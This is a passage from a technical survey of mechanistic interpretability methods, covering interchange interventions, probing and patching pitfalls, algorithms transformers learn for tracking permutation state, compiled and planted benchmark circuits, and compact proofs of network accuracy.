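The theorem guarantees that such a map exists, but not that training can find it. Sutter, Minder and colleagues therefore trained maps of increasing complexity on a small feed-forward network for hierarchical equality. With a linear map, IIA for the equality variables fell sharply in the third layer, but with a non-linear map it was close to perfect in every layer. The most complex map reached an IIA of more than 80% even on a network with random weights.

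An algorithm that copies the first item into a variable and computes the answer from it was harder to align. IIA stayed at around 50% with every kind of map. A non-linear map trained on only 1,000 swaps got over 99% of them right, but with 1.28 million swaps it never passed 55%, even on its training data. The map was evidently too small to encode every case, which the proof requires it to do.

They also tested four language models from the Pythia family on the two-name task. The algorithm's variable was which of the two names the sentence repeats. Only the 160-million and 410-million-parameter models learned the task, but non-linear maps aligned the algorithm with all four sizes. The alignment was perfect even for models with random weights, but weaker for the trained models with 31 million and 70 million parameters. Networks that can't do the task violate the theorem's fifth assumption,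 so in practice the problem extends beyond the cases the proof covers.

### Restricting the map

One response is to allow only simple maps. The 410-million-parameter model started to learn the two-name task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer non-linear map gave almost perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) at every stage of training, even before then. The IIA of linear maps followed the model's own accuracy much more closely, so a linear map can help distinguish a network that has learned the task from one that hasn't.

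This test works only if the network stores its variables linearly. Geiger and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no variable stored non-linearly in a pretrained large language model, but small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do store variables non-linearly. Geiger and colleagues hold that whether a network implements an algorithm always depends on which maps between the two are allowed. Sutter, Minder and colleagues share the intuition that their own results favour linear maps but say they can't justify it formally.

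Another restriction is to match each of the algorithm's variables to its own separate group of network variables. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) lists this among the measures that reduce, but don't eliminate, the risk of a map built to pass the test. It also recommends intervening on several variables at once, which can reveal interactions that single swaps miss. On the four-node graph, inserting d(a) = 1 and d(b) = 1 together should give min(4, 3) = 3.

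Linear maps can also produce false alignments. A rotation has to read and write a value along the same direction. In the example with u and v, a swap can therefore shift v by at most half the difference in u, so the illusion needs later layers to multiply v by at least 2. A general linear map can read along one direction, write along another, and amplify the value as much as necessary, unless the two directions are exactly perpendicular. Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map can join any direction that separates the inputs to any direction that steers the output, if the inputs are separated clearly enough. They call the result a parasite feature. Both directions may be active in ordinary runs, unlike in Makelov and colleagues' illusion. Rotations can also produce parasite features, but under stricter conditions.

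To demonstrate this, they invented a rule that no English speaker follows, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones ("the woman next to the counter are"). In Pythia-1b, they applied a rotation, then a general linear map on two coordinates, and swapped one of the two. The swaps made the verb's number depend strongly on the subject's gender, including on held-out sentences.

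A second experiment tested a variable that researchers had seriously proposed, the carry in two-digit addition. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 involves a carry and 18 + 11 = 29 does not, so swapping the carry from the second sum into the first should give 81. Rotations had failed to find this variable in Llama-3.1 8B, although the model gets over 99% of the sums right. The slightly more flexible map found a variable that behaved like the carry.

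Sutter, Yao and colleagues then moved activations to points all over the two-dimensional space. Sums with and without a carry differed along one diagonal, but the answer changed by 10 only along the other. In subject-verb agreement, a genuine case, the inputs already lay in the regions that produced their own outputs. Removing the two dimensions barely reduced addition accuracy, from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.12% on average. The researchers acknowledge that backup components could have compensated for the removal. However, the researchers could also use the direction that separates carries to change answers by amounts other than 10, which a real carry would not do.

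### Testing the map on new inputs

A map that has memorised its training examples should fail on new ones. In the two-name experiments, the training and test sentences differed but could contain the same names. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues used separate sets of names for training and testing, they could no longer align the algorithm with the randomly initialised 410-million-parameter model. With the trained model, the non-linear map still gave perfect IIA, and the linear map did reasonably well. Testing on new names therefore distinguished the trained network from the random one, even with a non-linear map.

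Testing on held-out inputs doesn't rule out every false alignment. The parasite features passed this test because they depend on directions that also exist for new inputs. The example with u and v would pass on every graph.

A failed search is also hard to interpret. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) describes using Boundless DAS to search two versions of a model for the carry in four-digit addition, with 1,024 training pairs for each version. On 64 held-out pairs, the swaps produced the exact predicted answer for 1.6% in one version and 12.5% in the other. Scores were also low on the data used to choose between runs, at 3.1% and 9.4%, so the problem wasn't just a failure to generalise. The model may not hold the carry as a separate variable, or it may hold it in a form or place that this search couldn't reach.

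### Combining algorithms and sorting inputs

An intermediate score such as 70% could mean that the algorithm is mostly right or that it is misleading. Pîslar and colleagues suggest that the network may be in different stages of a computation on different inputs, and combine several algorithms to describe it. They assign each input to one of these algorithms or, if none fits, to a trivial algorithm whose only variable is the final answer. The strength of the combined account is the share of inputs assigned to the nontrivial algorithms.

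To assign the inputs, they computed the result of swapping between every pair of the 1,000 possible sums. They then added inputs to each group as long as its average IIA stayed above a threshold. At layer 7 of the addition network, combinations covered more inputs than any single algorithm when the threshold was between 90% and 100%. At 80%, there was no difference.

They did the same for a version of GPT-2 small fine-tuned on Boolean logic, with 64 possible inputs. When they required an IIA of 100%, no single algorithm covered more than about half of the inputs, while one combination covered 75% and another 88%. However, they used the same swaps to choose the groups and to score them. A larger set of algorithms can cover more inputs partly by chance, and the groups need not follow any rule that would predict where a new input belongs.

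Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, add such a rule. They build a graph whose nodes are inputs and join two inputs if swapping the variable between them succeeds in both directions. They search for large groups in which at least 98% of pairs are joined, then train a classifier to predict whether a new input belongs to the group.

The first test used GPT-2 small, fine-tuned to compute "(o₁ and o₂) or o₃", where each o is the result of comparing two tokens. At one location in layer 7, the final answer had an IIA of about 78%. In the largest group of compatible inputs, "o₁ and o₂" was always false, so the answer was o₃. The location held o₃, which matches the answer whenever "o₁ and o₂" is false. Repeating the procedure identified "o₁ and o₂" as an intermediate variable, and then o₁ as one of its parts. This distinguished the network's method from the logically equivalent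 "(o₁ or o₃) and (o₂ or o₃)".

Li and colleagues used the same procedure to find where a hypothesis about Gemma-2-2B-Instruct fails. The model read ten statements, such as "John fills a cup with beer", and answered a question about one of them. The hypothesis was that the model stores the position of the relevant statement. Only 24% of pairs were compatible, but the hypothesis worked well when the relevant statement was in one of the first three positions or the last. Its IIA was 90% on new inputs selected by a classifier based on position, and 98% on those selected by a classifier based on the model's internal features.

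High accuracy within a group can also be trivial. Li and colleagues looked in Llama-3.1 8B for a variable holding the language spoken in a city, but IIA was only 14.3%. The procedure found one group of mostly English-speaking cities and another of Spanish-speaking ones, each with about 98% IIA. But swapping the language between two English-speaking cities should leave the answer unchanged, so an intervention that did nothing would also score high. Swaps between languages mostly failed, and Li and colleagues conclude that the directions they found do not represent language in general.

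## What goes wrong when the algorithm has a clear intermediate state

A clear intermediate state lets a researcher make exact predictions. For example, if a network runs Bellman-Ford on the four-node graph, changing d(a) from 2 to 1 should change the answer to 4. Few behaviours of language models allow predictions this precise.

A clear intermediate state also makes a wrong explanation easy to believe, because a network can contain the expected values without using them, or solve the task with different ones.

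### A probe can read a state that the network doesn't use

The vector at a may still hold d(a) after t has received its messages from a and b in the second step. A probe could then read d(a) perfectly, but patching it could no longer change the answer.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found this pattern in a vision transformer they had fine-tuned to count objects. In the last layers, a linear probe could read the total count from a single object's position with over 90% accuracy, but replacing the activations there no longer changed the answer. In the middle layers, probes did poorly, yet copying one object's activations from a two-object image into a one-object image changed the answer from 1 to 2. A weak probe result therefore doesn't show that a position is irrelevant. In a similar test with three objects, the answer rose from 1 to 2 but never reached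 3, so the copied activations held only rough information about the count.

The way researchers fit a probe can also mislead them. A linear regression probe adds up activations, with one weight for each direction in activation space. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, show that if the directions are uncorrelated with one another, the fitted weights are

weight = (covariance with the target) / ( variance + λ/n )

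where n is the number of examples and λ is a penalty on large weights, which is zero in ordinary regression. Without a penalty, a direction in which the activations barely vary can get an enormous weight.

Suppose a network stores d(a) along a direction with a variance of 4 and a covariance of 4 with d(a), so the probe gives it a weight of 1. Another direction, which later layers don't use, has a variance of 0.0001 and, by chance, a covariance of 0.001 with d(a), so its weight is 10. The smallest change to the activations that raises the probe's reading by 1 is then mostly along the unused direction, and the value that later layers use rises by only 0.01. If λ/n is 0.1, the weights become 0.98 and 0.01, and the smallest change that raises the reading by 1 raises the used value by 1.02.

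Emneby and colleagues tested this on a small transformer that predicts symbols from a random process with three hidden states. The best prediction depends on the probability of each hidden state, so the correct intermediate state is again a short list of numbers. The probe without a penalty read these numbers with a mean squared error of 0.00009, compared with 0.004 for a probe with a penalty. But moving the activations along its directions hardly changed the network's predictions, which missed the correct ones by 0.21, compared with 0.002 for the probe with a penalty. The probe without a penalty also read the state better on held-out sequences, so the usual check for overfitting would not have revealed the problem.

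They recommend trying a range of penalties and keeping the one whose interventions come closest to the correct output. This requires knowing the correct output, which is possible when the state is clear. Tuning the penalty only partly solves the problem. When Emneby and colleagues probed Llama-2-7B for people's birth years, the best penalty reduced the intervention error from 13.7, the same as with no intervention, to 7.1, while distributed alignment search (DAS) reached 6.4.

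*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compares the features a probe relies on with those the model relies on. Removing the features both use changed the model's output much more often than removing the same number of features that only the probe used.

### Restoring a state doesn't show what computed it

Every later step depends on the intermediate state, so restoring that state at any layer that holds it repairs the answer. Suppose a graph network has five layers, each of which adds to the vectors at the nodes. Layer 2 writes the distances at a and b, layers 3 and 4 don't change them, and layer 5 uses them to compute d(t). In the corrupted input, s–a has weight 5 and s–b has weight 6, so the answer is 8 instead of 5. The scores below come from working through this imaginary network by hand.

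| Layer | Score after restoring the vectors at a and b | Score after restoring only what the layer adds there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |

The middle column gives three layers equal credit, although only layer 2 does any computation on the distances. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the general problem with their "Nobel Peace Prize" neuron, whose clean value already reflects what every earlier component computed. A clear intermediate state makes the problem worse because a few activations hold the results of all the earlier computation.

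In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) found an extreme case in transformers that process a sequence of rearrangements. The last token accumulates the information needed for the answer, so replacing its activations almost always destroys the prediction. They left that token out of some of their patching experiments to find out which other tokens it draws on.

Restoring only what each layer adds, as in the last column, narrows the search to layer 2. It doesn't show how layer 2 obtained the distances, which could come from adding edge weights or from memorised training graphs. To find out, a researcher can search for the circuit that produces d(a), corrupting one input to layer 2 at a time and measuring d(a) instead of the final answer. Testing on graphs unlike those in training would then help to tell whether the model is adding weights or recalling training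 graphs.

### A corruption can change the state and the later inputs together

The second step of Bellman-Ford combines the state with the weights of a–t and b–t. If a corruption changes both the state and these weights, patching can't separate the part of the network that computes the state from the part that uses it. For three corruptions of the four-node graph, the table shows the effect of restoring the distances at all four nodes after the first step.

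| Change to the input | d(a), d(b) after step 1 | Corrupted answer | Answer with the state restored | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s–a to 5, s–b to 6 | 5, 6 | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| a–t to 5, b–t to 4 | 2, 4 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| All weights to 0, starting values swapped | 0, 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.4 |

The first corruption changes only the state, and the second changes only what the algorithm does with it, so both scores have a clear meaning. The third, which He and colleagues used in their shortest-path network, gives a score of 0.4 because t receives the correct distance of 2 from a over an edge whose weight is now zero. If the clean weights of a–t and b–t were 8 and 7, the clean answer would be 10 and the same patch would score 0.2, though the state would matter just as much.

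He and colleagues wanted the whole circuit, so a corruption that changes everything was reasonable, and it recovered the ten edges that the theory predicted. They note that a corruption has to target the behaviour of interest, which is easy when a network was trained only to run an algorithm and harder when the algorithm is part of a larger task. In their seven-task network, the loss used for the search also included a term for the change in the nodes' hidden vectors, so an edge could score higher by altering the state even if the answer stayed the same.

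To find out what each edge does, a researcher needs at least two corruptions, one that changes the state and one that changes what later steps read. In larger graphs, there may be no way to separate these effects by changing the input, because Bellman-Ford reads every edge weight at every step. The alternative is to corrupt an edge weight in only one layer.

### A patched state can contradict the rest of the input

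Earlier, denoising changed a's distance to 2 in a graph where the edge s–a had weight 5. That contradiction did no harm because the algorithm stopped at the next step. Now suppose the network runs three steps, one more than it needs, and we patch d(a) after the first step.

| Patch | d(a) after step 1 | d(t) after step 2 | d(a) after step 2 | d(t) after step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean value 2, in the graph where s–a is 5 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
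| Corrupted value 5, in the graph where s–a is 2 | 5 | 6 | 2 | 5 |

In the first case the patch restores the clean answer permanently, because taking the minimum keeps a value that is too small. In the second case the network recomputes d(a) from the unchanged edge, and the answer is back to 5 by the third step. Noising therefore makes d(a) look unnecessary. The result resembles the one from the graph with two equal routes, where the minimum hid a backup, but here the only route of length 5 runs through a. A researcher can avoid the mistake by also corrupting the weight of s–a in the later steps, or by measuring d(t) right after step 2.

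A trained network could respond to such a contradiction less predictably than in this arithmetic example. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* proves that patching single coordinates can create states that never occur naturally. For example, if the natural activations fill a circle of radius 1, taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. Such a state can activate a pathway that ordinary inputs never use, as in the earlier example with u and v, so that the patch gives the expected answer for the wrong reason.

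In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen measured how well researchers could detect such cases. They planted extra pathways in four language models and designed them to stay inactive on every test prompt, so they knew which successful interventions depended on a planted pathway. On a task about choosing pronouns, the usual measures of how far patched activations lie from natural ones did worse than guessing at identifying these interventions, because their activations tended to lie closer to natural ones.

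Their alternative keeps each later neuron within the range it shows in ordinary runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the decision disappears. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored at least 0.82 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of range. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. The contradiction in the four-node graph is this harder kind, because a distance of 2 and a weight of 5 are both ordinary values. Also correcting for unusual combinations helped in most of these cases but not all.

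In the unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons leaving their usual range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did on one task when the search used a version of DAS that could not use the main directions of variation.

### The network may keep a different state from the textbook's

A network can also solve the task without using the textbook algorithm's intermediate state. For example, He and colleagues' network determined reachability from distances instead of marking visited nodes. Li, Guo and Andreas give a fuller example, with a task whose obvious state changes at every step.

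One study trained transformers to read a sequence of permutations (rearrangements of a set of objects) and output the order of the objects after each one. Each sequence had 100 permutations of either three objects (the group S3, with 6 possible orders) or five (S5, with 120). Most experiments started from a pretrained Pythia model with 160 million parameters.

The obvious method is to update the order one permutation at a time. Suppose the objects start as ABC and we swap the first two, then the last two, then the first two, then the last two. The order becomes BAC, BCA, CBA and CAB. A network that applied one permutation per layer would need about 100 layers for the full sequences, but this model has 12.

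Composing permutations is associative, so we can group them in any way as long as they stay in order. Each pair of swaps in the example moves the first object to the end. Doing that twice turns ABC into BCA and then CAB, without passing through CBA. A transformer can use this by combining neighbouring permutations in the first layer, neighbouring pairs in the second, and so on. Seven layers are then enough for 100 permutations. After the first layer, the fourth token holds the rule "move the first object to the end", which gives no information about the current order without the result of the first two swaps. The third token computes CBA for its own output, but only in the second layer, at the same time as the fourth token computes CAB, so the fourth token never uses CBA. No layer needs to pass the running order from left to right.

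### Telling the algorithms apart

Li and colleagues listed four algorithms and worked out what patching and probing should show for each.

- The sequential algorithm applies one permutation per layer.
- The parallel algorithm computes everything in a fixed number of layers. They describe one only for S3.
- The associative algorithm combines groups that double in size with each layer.
- The parity-associative algorithm first works out whether the total number of swaps is odd or even (the parity) in a fixed number of layers. It then finds the rest of the answer associatively. Parity rules out half of the possible orders.

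The patching experiment changed the first permutation in a sequence to get a corrupted run. At each layer, it restored the clean activations of all tokens up to a chosen point and measured how much this recovered the clean answer. If the information about the first permutation has already moved to a token beyond that point, restoring the earlier tokens does not recover the answer. The probing experiment trained linear classifiers to read the state and its parity at each layer.

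| Algorithm | Tokens that patching must restore | Probe for the state | Probe for parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | One more with each layer | Accuracy rises in a straight line | Straight line, or no improvement |
| Parallel | Only the first in early layers, then all | Perfect after a few layers | Perfect after a few layers |
| Associative | Twice as many with each layer | Accuracy rises exponentially | Exponential, if the state's encoding reveals parity |
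| Parity-associative | Depends on the parity of the two answers | Accuracy rises exponentially | Perfect after a few layers |

The last row shows that averaging can hide a mechanism. If the clean and corrupted answers have the same parity, the network's parity value is already correct and patching only has to restore the rest of the answer, which produces the associative pattern. If the parities differ, the network has stored the wrong parity at the last token after a few layers, and restoring part of the sequence can no longer correct it. This produces a pattern like that of the parallel algorithm.

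Suppose a patch scores 1 on every pair with matching parity and 0 on an equal number of other pairs. Its average score of 0.5 would suggest that it partly restores every answer, when it restores half of them fully and the rest not at all. Li and colleagues therefore also plotted the two kinds of pair separately. The associative models gave the same exponential curve for both, while the parity-associative models gave two very different patterns.

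### Which models learned which algorithm

For both S3 and S5, Li and colleagues found evidence that some models learned the associative algorithm and others learned the parity-associative algorithm. They found no sign of the sequential or parallel algorithms. Patching and probing always identified the same algorithm in a given model. Only the parity-associative models had early attention heads that attended mostly to odd permutations.

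Models of the same kind could learn different algorithms just because they saw the training data in a different order. GPT-2 models split roughly evenly between the associative and parity-associative algorithms, whether or not they were pretrained. Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm if pretrained and the parity-associative one if trained from scratch. Model size made little difference. Training a model on parity first pushed it towards the parity-associative algorithm, even if it was a pretrained Pythia model that would otherwise have learned the associative one.

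The associative models generally handled longer sequences. In the parity-associative models, parity stayed correct at lengths where the full answer was starting to be wrong.

Li and colleagues caution that a model running the associative algorithm should show these patterns, but a model that shows them may be doing something more complicated. Their patching experiments follow information about the first permutation, so any method that moves this information along at the same rate would give the same result, regardless of what information the tokens in between hold. An interchange intervention on the combined effect of a group of permutations would be a stricter test.

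The result may not carry over to other kinds of state. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave pretrained language models descriptions of objects in boxes, followed by instructions to add, remove or move objects. In CodeLlama-13B, probes at the last token of the question predicted with nearly 90% accuracy whether an object was in the box the question was about. Probes for the location of each object mentioned in the text, regardless of which box the question was about, stayed below 30%. The box's earlier contents did not appear in earlier layers either.

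Tang and colleagues conclude that the model gathers the relevant information in parallel once it reaches the question, without building up states across tokens or layers. They suspect that naming the objects in the text makes this shortcut possible. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) lists both associative grouping and this kind of looking back among the strategies transformers learn for tracking state.

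The remedy is to write down several candidate algorithms and their predictions before looking at the network, as Li and colleagues did. If they had searched only for the running order, they would have found it at the last token in the later layers, and could easily have concluded that the model updates the order step by step.

### Graph networks trained with and without the textbook's steps

Graph networks might seem less likely than transformers to depart from the textbook algorithm, since their structure resembles Bellman-Ford and the CLRS benchmark trains them on that algorithm's traces. *Mind The Gap* (Saldyt and Kambhampati, 2025) tested this by comparing trained networks with networks compiled from programs, much as Tracr compiles programs into transformers. It used graph attention networks, in which each node takes an attention-weighted average of its neighbours' vectors.

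The compiled Bellman-Ford network keeps four numbers at each node: its distance, whether the search has reached it, its predecessor and its own label. Attention scores fall steeply as a route gets longer, so the softmax puts nearly all its weight on the shortest one. In the second step on the four-node graph, node t compares a route of length 5 through a with one of length 6 through b. If the scores are −10 times these lengths, a gets 99.995% of the weight.

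Compiling the algorithm exposed a problem with the standard architecture. Edge weights influence how much attention a neighbour gets, but they aren't part of the vector it sends. Node t could therefore pick a as the best neighbour and receive a's distance of 2, with no natural way to add the 3 for the last edge. A trained network may pass the weights indirectly through the attention scores, or leave the addition to the output layers. Saldyt and Kambhampati added a direct route for the edge weights. Average accuracy on Bellman-Ford rose from 86.6% to 90.7%, but the best networks improved only from 92.2% to 92.7%.

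They then trained networks with and without the traces and tested them on larger graphs than those in training.

| Algorithm | With traces | Without traces |
|---|---|---|
| Bellman-Ford | 86.6% | 90.1% |
| Breadth-first search | 94.8% | 98.7% |
| Depth-first search | 11.8% | 16.5% |

The table's averages with traces for Bellman-Ford and breadth-first search mix runs with slightly different settings, such as with and without regularisation, so they are weak evidence that traces do harm. The best runs were almost equal, at 92.2% with traces and 91.8% without for Bellman-Ford, and 99.7% with and 100% without for breadth-first search. The safer conclusion is that these networks can learn both tasks without seeing the intermediate states. Veličković and colleagues found in 2019 that training on intermediate distances helped a different graph network considerably, so the value of traces may depend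 on the architecture.

Networks trained on traces predicted them well only in the early steps, even for breadth-first search, where their final answers were nearly always right. Saldyt and Kambhampati note that such a network presumably does track which nodes it has reached, and that the errors may come from translating its internal state into trace predictions. Poor trace predictions are therefore weak evidence that the network lacks the intermediate state.

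Saldyt and Kambhampati also measured how closely each network agreed with the source algorithm, using the accuracy of its trace predictions and the match between its attention and the algorithm's. Neither measure was strongly related to the accuracy of the answers, so high accuracy is weak evidence that a network follows the algorithm's steps.

Low agreement is also hard to interpret, since a network could run Bellman-Ford and still attend differently, for example by splitting attention between two equally short routes. Intervening on the distances would be more informative. If a trained network adds edge weights only in its output layers, no activation at t will behave like d(t) = 5 when we swap in a value from another graph, even if the network's answers are accurate.

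## Known circuits and proofs as checks

Saldyt and Kambhampati knew what their compiled graph networks computed because they had written the programs. Researchers likewise build transformers with known circuits so that anyone can see when a discovery method finds the wrong circuit. A proof about a network is another check, and it covers every input in a stated set rather than only a sample.

### Compiling a program into a transformer

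Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) explain in *Tracr* how the compiler that Vaidyanathan and colleagues used turns programs written in a language called RASP into transformer weights. RASP has two kinds of instruction. One changes the value at each token separately, as a feed-forward block does. For each token, the other selects which tokens to read from and averages their values, as an attention head does.

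The example program from Miller and colleagues computes the proportion of x's so far at each position. It marks each x with 1 and every other letter with 0, then averages the marks up to that position. For the input "xacx" the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. Tracr represents the program as a graph of operations and lists the values each operation can produce, which is possible because the vocabulary and input length are limited. It then builds a block for each operation, assigns the blocks to layers so that each comes after those it depends on, gives every variable its own directions in the residual stream, and writes out the weights. The residual stream has 14 dimensions, of which twelve encode the input, one holds the marks and one holds the running proportion. One feed-forward block and one attention head perform the whole computation, and the other two blocks do nothing.

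On a network compiled from a known program, a good method should return exactly the components that compute the output, and the older methods mostly do. Conmy and colleagues included compiled programs in their 2023 comparison, where ACDC did about as well as subnetwork probing, a form of mask learning over whole components. But Lindner and colleagues call tests on compiled models a minimum bar. Most of the weights and activations in compiled networks are zero, and no two variables share a direction. These networks also mostly lack the interactions that distort patching scores in GPT-2 small.

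Lindner and colleagues tried to make their networks more realistic by training a projection that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions, with all other weights frozen. The proportion program still worked with 6 dimensions instead of 14. A sorting program also stayed almost perfectly accurate, but its layers' outputs no longer matched those of the original (average cosine similarity was about 0.8). The compiled network had used a separate direction for each position a number could move to, but the compressed one stored the position as a single value, so training the projection alone was enough to make the compiler's labels wrong.

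### Training a network to contain a circuit

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) train a new transformer to follow the compiled program. They assign each step of the program to a head or feed-forward block. During training, they apply interchange interventions to these steps and penalise the transformer if its output differs from the program's.

This penalty alone does not stop the other components from affecting the answer, and Gupta and colleagues found that they did affect it. They therefore added a second penalty, which applies whenever swapping a component outside the circuit changes the output. They trained each network until both kinds of swap gave the required output on every validation example. The collection has 86 small transformers, with up to four heads per layer. Of these, 85 follow compiled programs and one follows a simplified version of the two-name circuit.

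Gupta and colleagues ran five discovery methods on 16 of these networks and measured how well each method ranked the circuit's edges above other edges. ACDC did significantly better than subnetwork probing (p ≈ 0.0004), and a randomly chosen ACDC score was higher than a randomly chosen subnetwork probing score about 74% of the time. EAP-IG was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC, and plain EAP did poorly.

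The result for EAP may reflect the networks more than the method. Gupta and colleagues found that the gradients in their models were very small, possibly because they had trained the models until every swap succeeded. In Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, EAP came close to EAP-IG on ordinary trained models. This also weakens Gupta and colleagues' argument that a method that fails on their networks will fail on large language models.

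It is unclear whether planted circuits are tidier than learned ones. The weights in InterpBench are distributed much like those of an ordinarily trained network, whereas Tracr's are not. Gupta and colleagues ran ACDC on compiled, planted and ordinarily trained networks for 11 tasks, ablated everything ACDC rejected, and compared the resulting accuracies. By this measure, the planted networks were closer to the ordinary ones than the compiled networks were. This shows that ACDC responds similarly to planted and ordinary networks, but not that their circuits are similar, because nobody knows the circuits in the ordinary networks. Each planted network also performs a single task with a single circuit, while a language model has to fit many circuits into the same weights.

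The planted circuits aren't perfect either. Components outside them had no effect under mean ablation but did under zero ablation. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the circuits may not be entirely true, but point out that zero ablation is widely considered unreliable.

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, used ten of these networks to test the faithfulness score itself. They replaced parts of each planted circuit with other components to make rivals of the same size, then scored all the circuits by KL divergence. They judged each circuit by its agreement with the full network, meaning how often the two gave the same answer on new inputs when activations outside the circuit were resampled. When the faithfulness score also used resampling, the worse circuit scored better in at most 9.3% of comparisons between a planted circuit and a rival, and the average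 loss of agreement was never more than 0.34 percentage points. With zero ablation, the worse circuit scored better in up to 77.2% of comparisons. On one network this happened in 71.7% of comparisons, and the circuits that wrongly scored better agreed with the full network 61 percentage points less often.

Both the evaluation measure and the way Gupta and colleagues trained the networks favour resampling. Still, a score that often ranks a wrong circuit above the planted one is a poor guide for even a good search.

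### Proving how accurate a network is

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied learned circuits in 151 transformers that they trained to return the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each transformer had one layer with one attention head and no feed-forward block, and the average accuracy was 99.92%.

The head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number 1 smaller, almost regardless of the last number in the list, where the network gives its answer. In the list 40, 12, 7, 25, almost all the attention therefore goes to 40, but in 40, 39, 39, 39, only about 53% does.

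Gross and colleagues prove lower bounds on accuracy using a calculation on a network's weights. They prove that, for any network of this architecture, the result can't exceed the true accuracy, so running the calculation on a particular network gives a guaranteed lower bound for that network. The simplest calculation tries all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 inputs. It gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of how the network works, but the number of inputs to try grows exponentially with input length.

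An explanation shortens the proof by removing cases. The head outputs a weighted average, so if the network is right whenever all the numbers other than the largest and the last are the same, it is also right when they differ. The proof then needs to consider at most 64³ combinations of the largest number, the last number and the repeated number. Since position hardly matters, the proof can assume the worst order for each combination without weakening the result much. Since attention depends mainly on a number's size, it can also group all the numbers well below the largest.

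| Proof | Operations | Free quantities left unexplained | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 141 trillion | 1 billion | 99.92% |
| Combinations of three numbers | 34 million | 16,000 | 95.3% |
| Also group the small numbers | 2 million | 8,000 | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding errors | 2 million | 8,000 | 34.9% |

(The figures are averages over the 151 networks, with the counts rounded to powers of two.)

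Gross and colleagues compare the proof's treatment of unexplained parts to a pessimal ablation, which gives each part the most harmful value. In the four-node graph where d(b) could be anything from 1 to 7, resampling gave answers of 3, 4 or 5. A pessimal ablation would always set d(b) to 1 and get 3. For the input 40, 39, 39, 39, a rough calculation using average weight values gives 40 a lead of about 1.5 in the logits. The direct route from the last number to the output, which bypasses the head, adds entries with a typical size of 2.5. A proof that assumes the worst about that route may therefore have to count this input as wrong even if the network gets it right.

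The last two rows of the table show how much a little more understanding can improve the bound. Suppose f is 0 when g is 10, and 10 when g is 0, because both depend on the same number y. Their sum is always 10, but a proof that minimises them separately gets a lower bound of 0. If we know that g depends mostly on y, we can add g's average for each y to f before minimising, which brings the bound back to nearly 10. This step doubled the guaranteed accuracy with about the same amount of computation.

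The quality of the explanation also affects the bound at a fixed proof length. Among the 151 networks, those whose attention came closer to depending only on the size of a number tended to get tighter bounds from proofs that rely on this simplification. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends using compact proofs to grade explanations for both accuracy and simplicity. Each bound covers one set of weights and all 16.8 million inputs. If a network is 99.9% accurate but its bound is 70%, the gap measures how much the explanation leaves out.

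Noise that the researchers couldn't explain prevented tighter bounds. The matrix that determines attention is a product of four smaller matrices. Its strongest direction is about 600 times as strong as the next, so replacing the whole product with that direction causes little error. But multiplying the matrices out takes a lot of computation, and replacing each of them separately leaves four small errors. Because the researchers didn't know how these errors combine, the proof had to allow for them reinforcing one another at every step. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless.

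Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors cancel, which would make the problem worse in deeper networks. They also found no substantially shorter way to verify that the head copies correctly. The theorem of Nerem and colleagues avoids this difficulty and covers graphs of any size, but it applies only to networks whose loss is close to the minimum.

### Circuits with guarantees

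One can also prove things about a circuit instead of the whole network. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a verifier, a program that proves limits on a network's output over a continuous region of inputs. They join the network and the proposed circuit into one larger network and ask the verifier whether the two outputs can ever differ by more than a chosen tolerance. They certify two properties:

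- Input robustness: the circuit stays within the tolerance for every input in a small neighbourhood of the chosen images, with the rest of the network held at fixed values.
- Patching robustness: the circuit stays within the tolerance on the chosen images, whatever values the rest of the network takes, provided some input in the region produces them.

One study removed components one at a time, as ACDC removes edges, and compared testing each removal on sampled inputs with verifying it. The table shows the results for input robustness.

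| Images | Circuit size, sampled | Robust, sampled | Circuit size, verified | Time, verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| MNIST (digits) | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

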